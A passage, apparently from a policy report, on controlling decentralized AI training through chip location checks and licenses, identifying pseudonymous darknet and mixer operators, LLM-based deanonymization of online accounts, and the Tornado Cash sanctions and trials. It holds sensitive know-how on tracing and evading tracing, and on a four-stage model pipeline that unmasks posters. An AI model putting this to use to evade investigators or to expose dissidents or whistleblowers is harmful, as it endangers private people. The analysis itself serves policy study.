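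CSET is more cautious and calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial". In the more than 10 million scenarios its researchers simulated, physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than the delay method. But the researchers think people have paid too little attention to the method's weaknesses. They expect it to produce leads and make smuggling more expensive, and they recommend following up the leads with inspections.

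One weakness is that someone with physical access to a chip might extract its secret key, which would make the chip's replies worthless as evidence. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* describes this risk and proposes identifying each chip by small physical differences in its hardware instead.

A more serious weakness for decentralized training is that a location check doesn't identify a chip's user or show what the chip is doing. A registered chip in an approved data center can contribute to a prohibited training run just as well as a smuggled one, and it will pass every location check.

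### Licenses that expire

Chips could also require a digitally signed license, which a regulator or manufacturer would issue for a limited time or amount of computing. If the owner didn't renew it, the chip would slow down or stop. In one scheme, called offline licensing, a chip without a valid license falls to 1% of its normal speed. Intel already sells processors with features that customers pay to unlock, which suggests that such licensing is commercially workable.

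The security would have to be much stronger than Intel's, because some owners would physically possess the chip and have a strong motive to break the lock. One proposed design therefore spreads thousands of small security circuits over the chip, each of which controls something essential and checks the license independently. Ten thousand circuits of up to 40,000 transistors each would use at most 400 million of an H100's 80 billion transistors, or 0.5%. Another design puts a separate guard processor in a sealed case and destroys the processor's secrets if anyone opens the case.

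No working prototype of these designs exists. H100s already count their own operations, which could support a simple license, but engineers built those counters for finding faults, and owners may be able to tamper with them. Sastry and colleagues call remote enforcement of this kind "highly speculative". *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for the chips to become common. Even if work began now, licenses would not cover a large part of the world's chips before about 2032. By then chip manufacturing may be less concentrated, which would make it harder for a government to get every supplier to cooperate.

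Licenses have a large advantage over location checks because they could limit how much a chip computes wherever it is, so they could apply to a training run spread over hundreds of buildings. To use licenses against decentralized training, a regulator would still have to know which chips were working together, because each contributor's share could look ordinary.

### The Chip Security Act

The main American proposal does not include such licenses. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. That version would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a way of checking whether exported chips have gone to a forbidden destination. The department could choose delay-based checks or settle for periodic inspections.

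Supporters stress the bill's limits. *The Chip Security Act*, a page from the advocacy group Center for AI Safety, quotes a clause that bars interpreting the bill as requiring a kill switch or a lock that disables chips outside certain places.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

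Others think the bill is too weak. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) points out that "periodic" inspections need not be random or unannounced, so a dishonest owner could prepare for them. Rehman has no legal training, but the point is sound.

In early December 2026, Congress was considering this bill and two others on chip security for the annual defense act. Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed a group of such measures on the day of Huang's testimony, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The March text would cover chips that companies export or transfer abroad, but not chips that never leave the United States, including any that belong to an American contributor to a decentralized run.

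### Security and privacy objections

Foreign buyers have good reason to dislike chips that send information to American officials. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged location tracking and remote shutdown functions in its H20 chips, as Schneier (2025) noted in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*. Nvidia has said publicly that its chips should have no backdoors, kill switches or spyware.

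The objection is much stronger against licenses than against location checks. Whoever controls the licenses can shut down another country's data centers, and anyone who stole the signing keys might be able to do the same. Some researchers propose requiring several governments to agree before anyone withholds a license, but nobody has worked out such an arrangement in detail. Many states would probably refuse to depend on one, and some would buy Chinese chips instead.

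Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that checking a chip's location by signal delay doesn't reveal its exact position or the data it is processing. The accompanying registry is more sensitive, since it would list who owns valuable equipment and where they keep it. Being listed would be a modest burden for a cloud company but a larger one for an individual researcher, which is a good reason to exempt small owners.

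Occasional checks using the delay method would be enough to detect that a chip had moved to another country, although a smuggler could use the chip until the next check. The method therefore doesn't require real-time tracking, which Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues isn't feasible at scale.

### What chip controls miss

Chips that people already own are the largest gap. A state can add software checks to some of them, but it can't add new security circuits, and owners may refuse to install the software. If 1% of the 2025 stock went unregistered, that would be 157,000 H100-equivalents, enough for nearly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days. A decentralized project is unlikely to gather that many, but a 10²⁵ FLOP run would need only about one in fifty of them in that time.

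Most of these proposals don't cover consumer graphics cards, which Pluralis-8B's contributors mostly used. A registry that included these cards would have to track millions of gamers. Because each card is slow, the registry would require a great deal of surveillance to monitor fairly little computing power.

Rental marketplaces are websites that match owners of idle machines with people who want to use them. An owner may see only the renter's account name, and each owner supplies too little computing to cross a threshold. Asking every owner to investigate customers would make little sense. A government could instead require the marketplace to do it, since the marketplace handles the accounts and usually the payments. It is unclear whether the November rule would treat the machines on such a site as linked data centers.

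Some engineers have suggested limiting the connections between chips, so that nobody could combine a large number of them without approval. One version would cap traffic outside an approved group of chips at one gigabyte per second. This would badly slow ordinary training in a data center but would not hinder decentralized training, because the cap is more than 130 times the speed of a typical home upload connection. The cap might even encourage developers to adopt the methods that decentralized projects use.

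Almost all restrictions on chips and rented computing power would miss fine-tuning. A job that takes eight chips for an afternoon is far below any threshold for chip-hours, and the developer can use registered chips in an approved place. To identify a pseudonymous developer who fine-tunes on rented chips, cloud companies would have to check the identity of every customer, however small. Nearly all of those identified would be students, hobbyists and small businesses, and the developer could still avoid the check by fine-tuning a smaller model at home.

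### Is AI compute just distributed computing?

Milton Mueller thinks these gaps follow from a basic mistake about what AI is. In *Rethinking AI Governance* (2024), he argues that "AI" is a loose name for many uses of one worldwide system of computing devices, networks, data and software. In *It's just distributed computing*, he adds that machine learning dates from the 1950s and that its large-scale uses have raised the same public worries since the rise of the internet.

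On this view, a government can't regulate AI separately from the rest of computing. It would have to control chips, cloud companies, networks, data and software together, and no state has authority over all of them. Trying to acquire that authority would concentrate power dangerously and greatly harm free expression, competition and innovation.

A government can count chips without defining AI. The November rule sets its limit at 12 million units of processing performance, which nobody reaches with phones and laptops. A training run of 10²⁷ FLOP needs about 2% of the 2025 stock of AI chips. As Heim and Pilz told Transformer, the few companies that own enough hardware for frontier training are easy to monitor through their purchases. A government can watch these companies without supervising everyone else's computers.

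This seems a good answer for frontier training, though the November rule also partly supports Mueller. The Bureau of Industry and Security exempted commercial recommender systems, which choose what shoppers and social media users see, because it considers them less dangerous. These systems run on the same chips as language models, so even at this scale an official applying the exemption can't just count chips and has to find out what the customer's software does.

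The reply also weakens as the amount of computing falls. At 10²⁵ FLOP, a state has to account for nearly every AI chip in the world, and for a run like Covenant-72B it would need to watch many ordinary companies and laboratories. For fine-tuning, Mueller is essentially right, because the hardware it needs is already in offices and homes. A government that lowered its thresholds each year to keep up with better algorithms would gradually build the system of control that Mueller warns about.

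## Identifying the people behind a pseudonym

Chip controls miss nearly all fine-tuning, so a state that objects to a fine-tuned model usually has to find out who made it. Police have identified several people who ran darknet markets and mixers. In the best-known cases, they relied more on finding something the person had once done under a real name than on breaking anonymity software. Identifying them took between two and a half and ten years.

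### Old email addresses and open laptops

Silk Road, the first large darknet market, opened in early 2011 under an administrator who called himself Dread Pirate Roberts. In 2013 Gary Alford, an investigator at the US tax agency, searched the web for the earliest mentions of the market and found that a user named "altoid" had promoted it in January 2011. Later in 2011, altoid had advertised for a programmer on a Bitcoin forum and asked applicants to write to an email address containing the name Ross Ulbricht. This advertisement was the decisive link, and it had been public for more than a year before Alford found it.

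The email address showed that Ulbricht had promoted the site, but not that he ran it. Stronger evidence came from the market's server in Iceland, which the FBI copied in July 2013, and from an undercover agent who had taken over a Silk Road moderator's account. The agent was chatting with Dread Pirate Roberts when the FBI arrested Ulbricht in a San Francisco library that October, two years and eight months after the market opened. His laptop was open and logged in to the site. It held a diary and bitcoin wallets, to which a former FBI agent later traced about 700,000 bitcoins from the market's servers. The laptop made it much easier to refute his lawyers' argument at trial that he had founded the market and then handed it over to someone else.

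AlphaBay opened in December 2014 and became far larger than Silk Road. Its first welcome emails to new users included the administrator's personal Hotmail address in their headers. Years earlier, he had used that address alongside his full name, Alexandre Cazes, on a French-language computer forum. American investigators learned of the address in December 2016, and Thai police arrested Cazes in Bangkok the following July. Like Silk Road's administrator, he was logged in to his site as administrator when he was arrested, and his laptop was unencrypted. He died in custody a week later, before the United States could extradite him.

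Both men made the decisive mistake near the start, before they had much to hide. Becoming more careful later didn't help, because other people had kept copies of the old posts and emails.

Undercover work and informants can also go wrong. Two federal agents investigating Silk Road stole bitcoins and went to prison for it.

### Following bitcoin to a name

A Bitcoin user usually holds money at many addresses, so tracing starts with grouping addresses by likely owner. Someone who has 2 bitcoins at one address and 3 at another can pay 5 by spending from both in a single transaction, which investigators call co-spending. This requires the secret key for each address, so one person or organization probably controls both. If one transaction spends from addresses A and B, and a later one spends from B and C, investigators put all three in one group, or cluster.

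Companies such as Chainalysis sell software that does this for the whole blockchain. Chainalysis's Reactor program also groups addresses by behavior, according to Schwinger's *When blockchain analytics meet the 'Daubert' test* (2024). Large services tend to build their transactions in recognizable ways, and investigators can learn a service's patterns by sending it test payments. A third method uses outside information, such as leaked data, court documents and records that exchanges share.

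Tracing a pseudonymous developer's payments produces a name only when the money reaches a business that has verified its customer's identity. Most cryptocurrency exchanges must check identity documents, so an investigator who follows a payment to an exchange can demand the account holder's records.

Co-spending is the most reliable of these methods, but it assumes that all the addresses funding a transaction have the same owner. Some software breaks this assumption by letting several people combine their payments in one transaction. A single error of this kind can merge two whole clusters, so that every address in one appears to belong to the owner of the other.

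### Bitcoin Fog

Bitcoin Fog, which opened in 2011, was a mixer that held its customers' coins while it mixed them. American police arrested Roman Sterlingov, a Swedish national, at Los Angeles airport in April 2021, and a jury convicted him in March 2024 of conspiring to launder money and of transmitting money without a license. The judge sentenced him to twelve and a half years in prison. The government says the mixer handled about $336 million, including $78 million connected with darknet markets, according to *Sterlingov Appeal*, a report by L33tz and Baydakova from an outlet sympathetic to the defense.

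Reactor attributed more than 900,000 addresses to Bitcoin Fog. That established what the mixer had done, but not who ran it. To connect it with Sterlingov, prosecutors relied mainly on three things:

- **An exchange account.** Sterlingov had an account in his own name at Mt. Gox, an early Bitcoin exchange. Investigators followed 36 bitcoins from it through several steps to Bitcoin Fog.
- **The domain name.** Prosecutors said a chain of payments from his financial accounts had bought the mixer's web address.
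- **A shared internet address.** Somebody used the same address to log in to Sterlingov's account at Liberty Reserve, a payment service that has since closed, and to accounts that had dealt with Bitcoin Fog. Some of the logins were a minute apart.

Sterlingov says he was only a customer, which fits well with the evidence that he sent money to the mixer. But if the tracing is right, he also bought the mixer's domain, which is much harder to explain if he was only a customer.

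#### The dispute over the software

Before the trial, the defense called Reactor "junk science" and asked the judge to exclude testimony based on it. Under American rules, expert evidence must rest on reliable methods. Judges usually consider whether anyone has tested the method, whether other experts have reviewed it, how often it errs, and whether the field accepts it.

The error rate was the weakest point, because Chainalysis had not compiled one. Money Laundering Watch's *Blockchain analysis and related expert testimony admissible in criminal trial* (2024) describes some substitutes that prosecutors offered. A cooperating defendant's review of addresses grouped by Chainalysis's software put the software's accuracy at 99.9146%. An FBI analyst testified that exchanges' records regularly confirmed the software's results.

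The 99.9146% figure is weak evidence of accuracy for Bitcoin Fog, because it was measured on a different cluster and Bitcoin Fog was designed to confuse tracing. If the figure did apply, about 770 of the 900,000 addresses would be wrong. Checks against exchange records are similarly limited, because they cover only addresses that lead to a cooperative exchange.

The FBI also sent test payments through Bitcoin Fog and attributed five addresses to it by hand. The Reactor software had found four of them. The court took this as a sign that the software was more likely to miss an address than to include a wrong one. That may be true, but five addresses are too few to measure either kind of error.

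Jonelle Still, an expert for the defense from the rival company CipherTrace, accepted that co-spending was highly reliable but called the behavioral method error-prone. The judge gave this criticism little weight, partly because CipherTrace was developing its own version of the method. Fortune (2024) reports that Still also called Chainalysis's attributions "unverifiable" and pointed out that no standards body oversees such companies. Mastercard, which owned CipherTrace, then withdrew the testimony on the grounds that Still's own data was "unverifiable and unauditable". The withdrawal damaged the defense, but it also gives little reassurance about the industry.

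Independent checking is difficult because the companies keep parts of their methods secret. Chainalysis (2023) responded to a defense request about its source code by proposing a protective order. According to The Volokh Conspiracy, the defense received a more detailed account of the behavioral rules at the judge's urging. Publishing the rules would help criminals avoid them, but secrecy keeps outside researchers from finding errors.

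The judge admitted the evidence in February 2024, but courts don't accept every tracing expert. Schwinger describes a 2023 case in which a judge excluded an expert who couldn't name any tool he had used to review blockchain transactions.

#### The appeal

In his appeal, Sterlingov mainly argued that prosecutors had not tied him to a crime in Washington, D.C., and that the forensic evidence against him was circumstantial (Keely, 2025, *Bitcoin Fog Operator Fights Conviction Over Venue, Evidence*).

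At the hearing in May 2026, one judge focused on the shared internet address. A government expert had said one person was "likely" behind the logins. Defense experts thought the address probably belonged to a VPN, a service that sends many customers' traffic through the same address. The judge wanted to know how often such overlaps happen by chance but had found no testimony about it.

The strength of the evidence could depend heavily on how many people were using that VPN address at the time. Suppose there were 300, and one in a hundred had a Liberty Reserve account. A single overlap would then leave Sterlingov as one of three suspects. If only ten people were using the address, the overlap would be much stronger evidence. Repeated overlaps on different days would also quickly reduce the number of suspects.

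The argument about venue, meaning where the government may hold a trial, began with an undercover agent in Washington who wrote to Bitcoin Fog about laundering criminal money, got no answer, and used the service anyway. The defense said this would let any agent with a keyboard create a case against any website in the world. One judge asked whether Azerbaijan could likewise punish an American business for failing to register there. Prosecutors replied that Bitcoin Fog had handled more than a million deposits and withdrawals and could have asked its customers where they were.

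On September 25, 2026, the D.C. Circuit upheld the Bitcoin Fog conviction, finding the venue adequate and the forensic evidence reliable enough, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction*. Prosecutors in Washington can now cite the decision when they charge someone who ran an online service from abroad. It would help them less against a developer who uploads a model to a public host and never deals with the people who download it.

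Tracing a payment to an account doesn't show who used the account. In a crypto-theft trial in September 2026, the defense told jurors that prosecutors couldn't show "whose fingers were on the keyboard", as Law360's *CyberSec Pro Stole $53M In Uranium Finance Heist, Jury Told* reports. The seized laptops provided that evidence in the Silk Road and AlphaBay cases, but the case against Sterlingov depended much more on inference.

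Investigators can act on much weaker evidence before a trial. A search warrant requires only probable cause, a lower standard than expert testimony must meet. *In re Search Multiple Email Accounts Pursuant to 18 U.S.C. § 2703* (Faruqui, 2021) accepted address clustering as support for searching email accounts. An uncertain match can therefore expose someone's private messages long before anyone tests the match in court.

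### The people nobody has named or caught

The administrators of Agora, one of the largest markets after Silk Road, closed it in 2015, and no authority has publicly identified them. White House Market's administrators retired in 2021 and also remain unnamed.

Satoshi Nakamoto released the Bitcoin software in 2009, worked with other programmers online for about two years and then left. Journalists have proposed many candidates, but nobody has conclusively identified the person or group behind the name. An AI developer might likewise recruit volunteers and become famous under a pseudonym without being found. However, Nakamoto left almost all of the early coins untouched, which probably made identification harder by giving investigators few payments to trace.

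Some cryptocurrencies are designed to be hard to trace. Monero hides the amount of each payment and creates a new address for every recipient. In the design it adopted in 2022, it also lists each spent coin among 15 decoys, so an observer can't tell which one was spent. Co-spending analysis therefore works poorly on Monero. In 2020 the US tax agency offered contracts of up to $625,000 for tools that could trace it.

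Other kinds of evidence can still identify Monero users. Someone who buys it at one exchange and sells it at another may have given their name to both, and investigators can compare the times and amounts of the trades. Several large exchanges have also stopped listing it, which makes large sums harder to convert into ordinary money.

Knowing a person's name may not lead to a trial either. In May 2024 American, British and Australian authorities named Dmitry Khoroshev, a Russian, as the administrator of the ransomware group LockBit, and the United States offered up to $10 million for information leading to an arrest. Russia's constitution forbids extraditing its citizens, so the authorities could sanction him but not demand that Russia hand him over. Swedish law generally bars extraditing citizens to the United States, so Sterlingov might have had similar protection if he had not traveled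 to Los Angeles.

These cases make it hard to judge how often identification succeeds, because court records describe only the people whom police caught, and those people are probably more careless than the rest. Suppose 60 of 100 operators are careless, and police catch 80% of them but only 10% of the 40 careful ones. Police would then catch 48 careless operators and 4 careful ones. Someone reading the court records would find a careless mistake in 92% of the cases and might conclude that almost every operator makes one, even though 40% didn't and most of those would still be free.

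The records may also give a misleading picture of how police investigate, because prosecutors disclose the methods they need for a case and may prefer to keep other methods secret. Security researchers, for instance, doubted the FBI's explanation of how it found the Silk Road server.

There is also a bias in the opposite direction, because some of the people who seem to have escaped may not have been caught yet. The blockchain keeps old transactions permanently, so a payment that nobody could trace in 2011 may be traceable with better tools in 2021. Old forum posts carry a similar risk, and the tools for searching them have recently improved a great deal.

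### How language models link accounts

Alford found Ulbricht by searching old posts by hand. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could automate this kind of work.

In their first experiment, the researchers took 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. They summarized each person's posts, used a model to remove names, links and other direct identifiers, and gave the result to an AI agent with web search. The agent named 226 people correctly and 25 incorrectly, and mostly gave no answer for the rest. It identified 67% of the users (its recall), and 90% of the names it gave were right (its precision). Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

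For larger tests, the researchers built a system with four stages. A model first extracts identifying details from a person's posts, such as jobs, places and interests. A search then retrieves the most similar profiles from a large pool. Another model compares these candidates and picks one or none. Finally, the system gives each match a confidence score and reports only those above a level the user chooses. Raising that level reduces mistakes but also yields fewer matches.

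| Test | People to match | Identified | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hacker News posts to a real name, using web search | 338 | 67% | 90% |
| Interviews with scientists to a real name, using web search | 33 | 27% | 82% |
| LinkedIn profile to one of 89,000 Hacker News accounts | 987 | 45% | 99% |
| Reddit users' older posts to their newer ones | 5,000 | About a third | 99% |
| Reddit users across film forums | 9,781 | 2.8% | 99% |

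The best older method, which compared lists of attributes such as employers and cities, found 0.1% of the matches in the LinkedIn test. Most of the improvement came from having a model reason about the candidates, since similarity search alone found 4.4% at the same precision.

People who have written more are much easier to identify. In the film test at 90% precision, the system identified 3.1% of users who had mentioned only one film in both sets of posts and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

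The high figures probably overstate how well this works on people who are hiding. Someone who links a LinkedIn profile isn't trying to stay anonymous and has probably revealed more in other posts too. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge this, but expect the rate of wrong guesses to carry over to other users. That is less certain. An investigator may search for somebody who isn't in the pool at all, and every name the system then gives is wrong. They describe the effect with this formula:

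precision = πT ÷ (πT + πW + (1 − π)F)

Here π is the share of people who have a true match in the pool. T is the share of those people whom the system matches correctly, and W is the share it matches wrongly. F is how often it names somebody when no true match exists.

Lermen and colleagues estimate that even if only one person in 10,000 had a match, the system could find 9% of those matches at 90% precision. To do that, it could give a false match for only about one in a million people who have no true match. They tested only about 5,000 such people, far too few to measure so low a rate. Even if the system made no false matches among those 5,000, the true rate could be as high as six in 10,000, and then only one or two of every hundred names it gave would be right. The tests in which everyone had a true match are much stronger evidence than this estimate.

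### Cheap leads and wrong names

The main change for investigators is lower cost. At the rates in the first experiment, checking 10,000 pseudonymous accounts would cost between $10,000 and $40,000 and produce about 6,700 correct names. An agency could look into thousands of minor cases instead of saving skilled staff for a few important ones. The models in these tests were from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

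The same search would also produce about 740 wrong names. Investigators should therefore treat a match as a tip and confirm it with records from a host, an exchange or a cloud company. A match would be weak evidence in court. An expert could report the system's precision on test profiles, but that figure is not the chance that a particular suspect is the right person.

Identifying people from their posts threatens innocent people more than careful offenders. Activists, abuse survivors and ordinary people discussing their health often post for years under one name without expecting anyone to investigate them, while an offender who expects a search has reason to write less. Governments could also use the method to find dissidents, and employers could use it to find whistleblowers. An agency looking for secret training runs would depend on those whistleblowers.

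Lermen and colleagues suggest that websites limit bulk access to posts and that AI companies watch for misuse. They doubt the companies could block this misuse, because each step looks like ordinary summarizing, searching or ranking.

### What AI developers have to expose

There is no comparable set of court cases about pseudonymous AI developers, so the following comparison is an inference from the cases above and from how AI projects work.

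| | Funded team | Paid contributor | Lone fine-tuner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| To recruit | Its plans, and usually its founders' names | A key and an internet address, to the organizers | Nothing |
| To be paid | Company accounts, investors and contracts | Token payments and an exchange account | Nothing, unless the person seeks money |
| To gain a reputation | A public record of earlier work | A key's history of contributions | A lasting name and a body of writing |
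| Most likely link to a person | Company records | An exchange or cloud company | Old posts or a reused name |

A funded team is the easiest to identify because it usually has a named company behind it, so an agency would rarely need any of these techniques. To stay pseudonymous, such a team would have to hide its identity from its own investors and staff.

Paid contributors are somewhat harder to identify, but payments leave records. Co-spending analysis is of little use on Bittensor because its ledger uses accounts, so an ordinary payment comes from a single address. An investigator can still follow a contributor's rewards to an exchange. Contributors who rent hardware also leave billing records with the supplier, and the organizers may have records such as the internet addresses from which people asked to join. A contributor who owns the hardware and never sells the tokens would leave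 much less evidence.

Lone fine-tuners vary the most in how easy they are to identify. Many want credit for their work, so they keep one name for years, describe their methods, answer questions and argue with other developers. The matching systems use this kind of writing, and Hacker News users probably resemble these developers more than most groups do. But a fine-tuner needs no staff, investors or customers, so someone who publishes a single model under a new name and wants neither money nor credit may leave an agency with little beyond the host's login records.

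Police may identify a pseudonymous developer too late to stop a model from spreading. Silk Road and AlphaBay each ran for more than two and a half years before police arrested their administrators. Those arrests removed the people who kept the markets running, whereas a published model can be used and copied without its author. If police took that long to identify the person who fine-tuned a model, they could punish that person and perhaps prevent the next model, but other people would already have copies of the first.

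## Holding developers responsible for software that runs without an operator

Once a state has identified a developer, it must still show that they are responsible for what others do with the software. Courts have examined this question most closely in cases about Tornado Cash, a cryptocurrency mixer whose core programs nobody can change or switch off. An American appeals court ruled that the government had no power to impose sanctions on those programs, but a Dutch court and an American jury have each convicted one of the mixer's three founders. No court appears to have decided a comparable case about an AI model.

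### How Tornado Cash works

Roman Storm, Alexey Pertsev, Roman Semenov and other contributors put Tornado Cash on the Ethereum blockchain in 2019. Its main programs are smart contracts called pools. Each pool accepts deposits of one fixed size, such as 100 ether (ETH, Ethereum's currency), because an observer could easily match unusual amounts. Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone (2025), in *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools*, describe how money moves through a pool:

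1. The user's computer picks a random secret and calculates a commitment from it, a kind of fingerprint that doesn't reveal the secret.
2. The user deposits 100 ETH together with the commitment, which the pool adds to a public list.
3. Later, the user sends the pool a zero-knowledge proof. It shows that the user knows the secret behind an unused commitment on the list, but not which one.
4. The pool checks the proof and pays 100 ETH to whatever address the user has chosen.

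If 1,000 deposits are in the pool and there are no other clues, an observer has a one in 1,000 chance of matching a withdrawal to the right deposit. But users often leave clues, for instance by withdrawing very quickly or reusing an address.

The new address needs some ether to pay Ethereum's transaction fee, and sending it from the old address would reveal the link between the two. Third parties called relayers solve this by submitting the withdrawal, paying the fee and keeping a small part of the money withdrawn.

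The opinion in the main American case, *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (Willett, 2024), explains which parts of the system people can still change. The developers could originally alter the pools but gave up that power in 2020 in a ceremony with more than 1,100 participants. They then created a DAO, whose members vote with a token called TORN.

| Part | What it does | Who can change it |
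| --- | --- | --- |
| Pools | Hold deposits and pay withdrawals | Nobody, since 2020 |
| Relayer registry | Lists relayers and collects fees from most of them | Token holders, by vote |
| Governance contract | Holds tokens locked for voting and pays their owners the relayers' fees | Token holders, by vote |
| Website | Gives ordinary users a simple way to reach the pools | Whoever runs it |

### The sanctions and the companies that followed them

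On August 8, 2022, the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) sanctioned the cryptocurrency mixer Tornado Cash, making it illegal for Americans to deal with it. OFAC said criminals had laundered more than $7 billion through the mixer, and stressed its use by North Korean hackers. A Dutch court later traced between $1.2 billion and $2.2 billion, but it counted only stolen ether.

Most of the large American companies connected to Tornado Cash complied within days. The code-hosting site GitHub removed the project's code and suspended its developers' accounts. Circle, which issues a token worth one dollar, froze about $75,000 of it at the listed addresses. Infura and Alchemy, through which many wallet programs reach Ethereum, blocked requests to the pools. Tether, which issues a competing dollar token, declined to freeze anything unless the authorities asked. GitHub restored the code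 in September, after OFAC explained that Americans could still publish and discuss it.

Use of the pools fell sharply. Daily deposits dropped by about 83%, according to *On How Zero-Knowledge Proof Blockchain Mixers Improve, and Worsen User Privacy* (2022). In *Regulating Decentralized Systems* (2024), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues found that transactions fell by about 72%. Cristodaro and colleagues found drops of more than 90% within a month on each of the three blockchains they examined. The studies use different measures and periods, which probably explains most of the differences between their figures.

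None of these figures isolates the effect of the sanctions. Dutch police arrested Pertsev two days after the announcement, and the website and code disappeared around the same time. Users may have left because they feared prosecution or because the mixer had become harder to reach.

Some large users kept using Tornado Cash. Between August 9 and October 1, 487 addresses deposited about 47,000 ETH, then worth $62.6 million, an average of nearly $130,000 per address. A smaller rival mixer gained a little business in August, but far less than Tornado Cash lost.

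The studies disagree about how much money remained in the pools. Brownworth and colleagues found that the balance rose above its earlier level in every Ethereum pool except the one for the largest deposits. Cristodaro and colleagues report that the Ethereum pools, which had held more than 200,000 ETH, lost over two-thirds of their value within 18 months and kept shrinking. But their own transaction counts don't fit this. Since every deposit in a pool is the same size, its balance is:

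deposit size × (number of deposits − number of withdrawals)

For the 100 ETH pool in June 2025, that gives 100 × (40,088 − 38,794) = 129,400 ETH. The three smaller pools bring the total to about 148,000 ETH, roughly a quarter below 200,000. So the sanctions seem to have reduced traffic through the pools much more than the money in them.

### Block producers and partial compliance

An Ethereum transaction takes effect only when someone includes it in a block, a batch of entries added to the ledger about every 12 seconds. Miners did this until September 2022, and earlier that year the mining pool Ethermine stopped processing deposits to and withdrawals from Tornado Cash. Ethereum then replaced miners with validators, who put up ether as security. Most validators now have specialists called builders assemble their blocks. A service called a relay passes the builders' blocks to the validator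 whose turn it is, who chooses one without seeing its contents.

Several relays promised to filter out transactions that broke the sanctions. *Ethereum's Proposer-Builder Separation* (2023) found that all of them let some through, though far fewer than other relays did. One reason was that relays could be slow to block newly sanctioned addresses. Flashbots, a leading relay, took two days to update its list after OFAC added new addresses on November 8, 2022.

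Even good filtering mostly slowed transactions down. *SoK* (2022), a survey of research on how Ethereum orders transactions, gives a median wait of 14.93 seconds for sanctioned transactions and 8.87 for others. The reason is simple arithmetic. If a share s of blocks is open to sanctioned transactions, the average wait for one of those blocks is about:

12 seconds ÷ s

If half of all blocks are open to the transactions, the wait is 24 seconds. It rises to two minutes if one in ten is open and 20 minutes if one in a hundred is, which a thief can easily tolerate. To exclude the transactions completely, validators would have to reject other people's blocks for containing them. Brownworth and colleagues saw no sign of this, though they didn't study it in detail.

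They did find that the system relied on very few companies. After a federal court in Texas upheld the sanctions in August 2023, some large builders began to leave out Tornado Cash transactions. Two builders then produced more than half of the blocks that included them. If both had stopped including these transactions, users would have waited longer, but other builders could still have included them.

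Brownworth and colleagues also found that blocks with Tornado Cash transactions earned lower fees than other blocks, and concluded that builders and validators accepted these transactions for philosophical reasons. The evidence doesn't quite support that conclusion. The lower fees suggest that nobody was bribing the builders and validators, but some of them may have been outside the United States, or may have doubted that the sanctions were legal.

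### Why an appeals court rejected the sanctions

Six Tornado Cash users who had lawful reasons for wanting privacy sued the Treasury. One had donated to Ukraine and feared that Russian hackers would trace the payment. They lost in the Texas court but won on appeal in November 2024, in an opinion Judge Don Willett wrote for a Fifth Circuit panel.

The case depended on the meaning of "property". A 1977 law allows the president to block property in which a foreign person has an interest. Willett held that property has to be something a person can own, and that owners can normally keep others from using what they own. Nobody can keep anyone out of the pools, and North Korean hackers could withdraw their money even under the sanctions.

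The Treasury also argued that the pools were contracts or services, which its regulations list as kinds of property. The Texas court had agreed that they were contracts and compared them to a vending machine, which offers to sell snacks to anyone who pays. Willett answered that a vending machine has an owner who can restock or unplug it, but a pool has nobody on the other side to make an agreement. A service requires human effort, so Willett classed the pools as tools that people use to provide one. Finally, the Treasury argued that Tornado Cash made money from the pools, as an inventor does from a patent. But the fees came from the relayer registry and went to holders who had locked their tokens, and the Treasury had not shown that any of them were foreign.

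The ruling is narrower than some of its supporters suggest. Willett accepted that people can own contracts they can change, did not decide whether the DAO is an entity the government can sanction, and noted that Congress could amend the law. Bloomberg Law's *‘Smart Contracts’ Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink* (2025) also emphasizes the distinction between contracts an operator can change and those nobody can. A developer who wants to avoid sanctions therefore has a reason to give up control, including the power to stop thieves.

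The Treasury lifted its sanctions on Tornado Cash on March 21, 2025, but kept its separate sanctions on Semenov. Cristodaro and colleagues found no clear recovery in weekly deposits, withdrawals or new users by June. Their data cover only about three months after the change and leave out copies of Tornado Cash and rival mixers that users might have moved to. Storm's upcoming trial may also have deterred users.

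Criminals can still use the pools. Barrington (2026), in *A Hacker Who Stole $270 Million Is Moving It Into Tornado Cash*, reports that the thief began sending tens of millions of dollars through the mixer that November. Low traffic makes this riskier for criminals than it used to be. Someone who added 1,000 deposits to the 1,294 in the largest pool in June 2025 would own 44% of the total, so investigators could reasonably suspect many of the later withdrawals.

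### The conviction of Alexey Pertsev

A Dutch court convicted Pertsev of money laundering in May 2024 and sentenced him to five years and four months in prison. He had told the court that the aim was to protect privacy, that users were responsible for any abuse, and that the technology made abuse impossible to prevent.

The judges rejected all of this, according to Rechtspraak's English statement, *Developer of Tornado Cash gets jail sentence for laundering billions of dollars*. They held that the founders were fully responsible for what Tornado Cash did because it worked as they had designed it. If Pertsev had wanted to be able to act against criminals, he should have built in a way to do so. The court also held that the mixer was more than a tool for its users, because the mixer itself carried out the concealment that constitutes money laundering.

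Pertsev belonged to chat groups that discussed thefts and the arrival of stolen ether in the pools, and he kept developing the software until his arrest. The court found that this showed intent because Pertsev had "consciously accepted the significant chance" of the crime, in the translation quoted in Blockworks' *Alexey Pertsev found guilty of money laundering, faces 64 months in prison*. Dutch law doesn't require that a defendant wanted the crime to happen.

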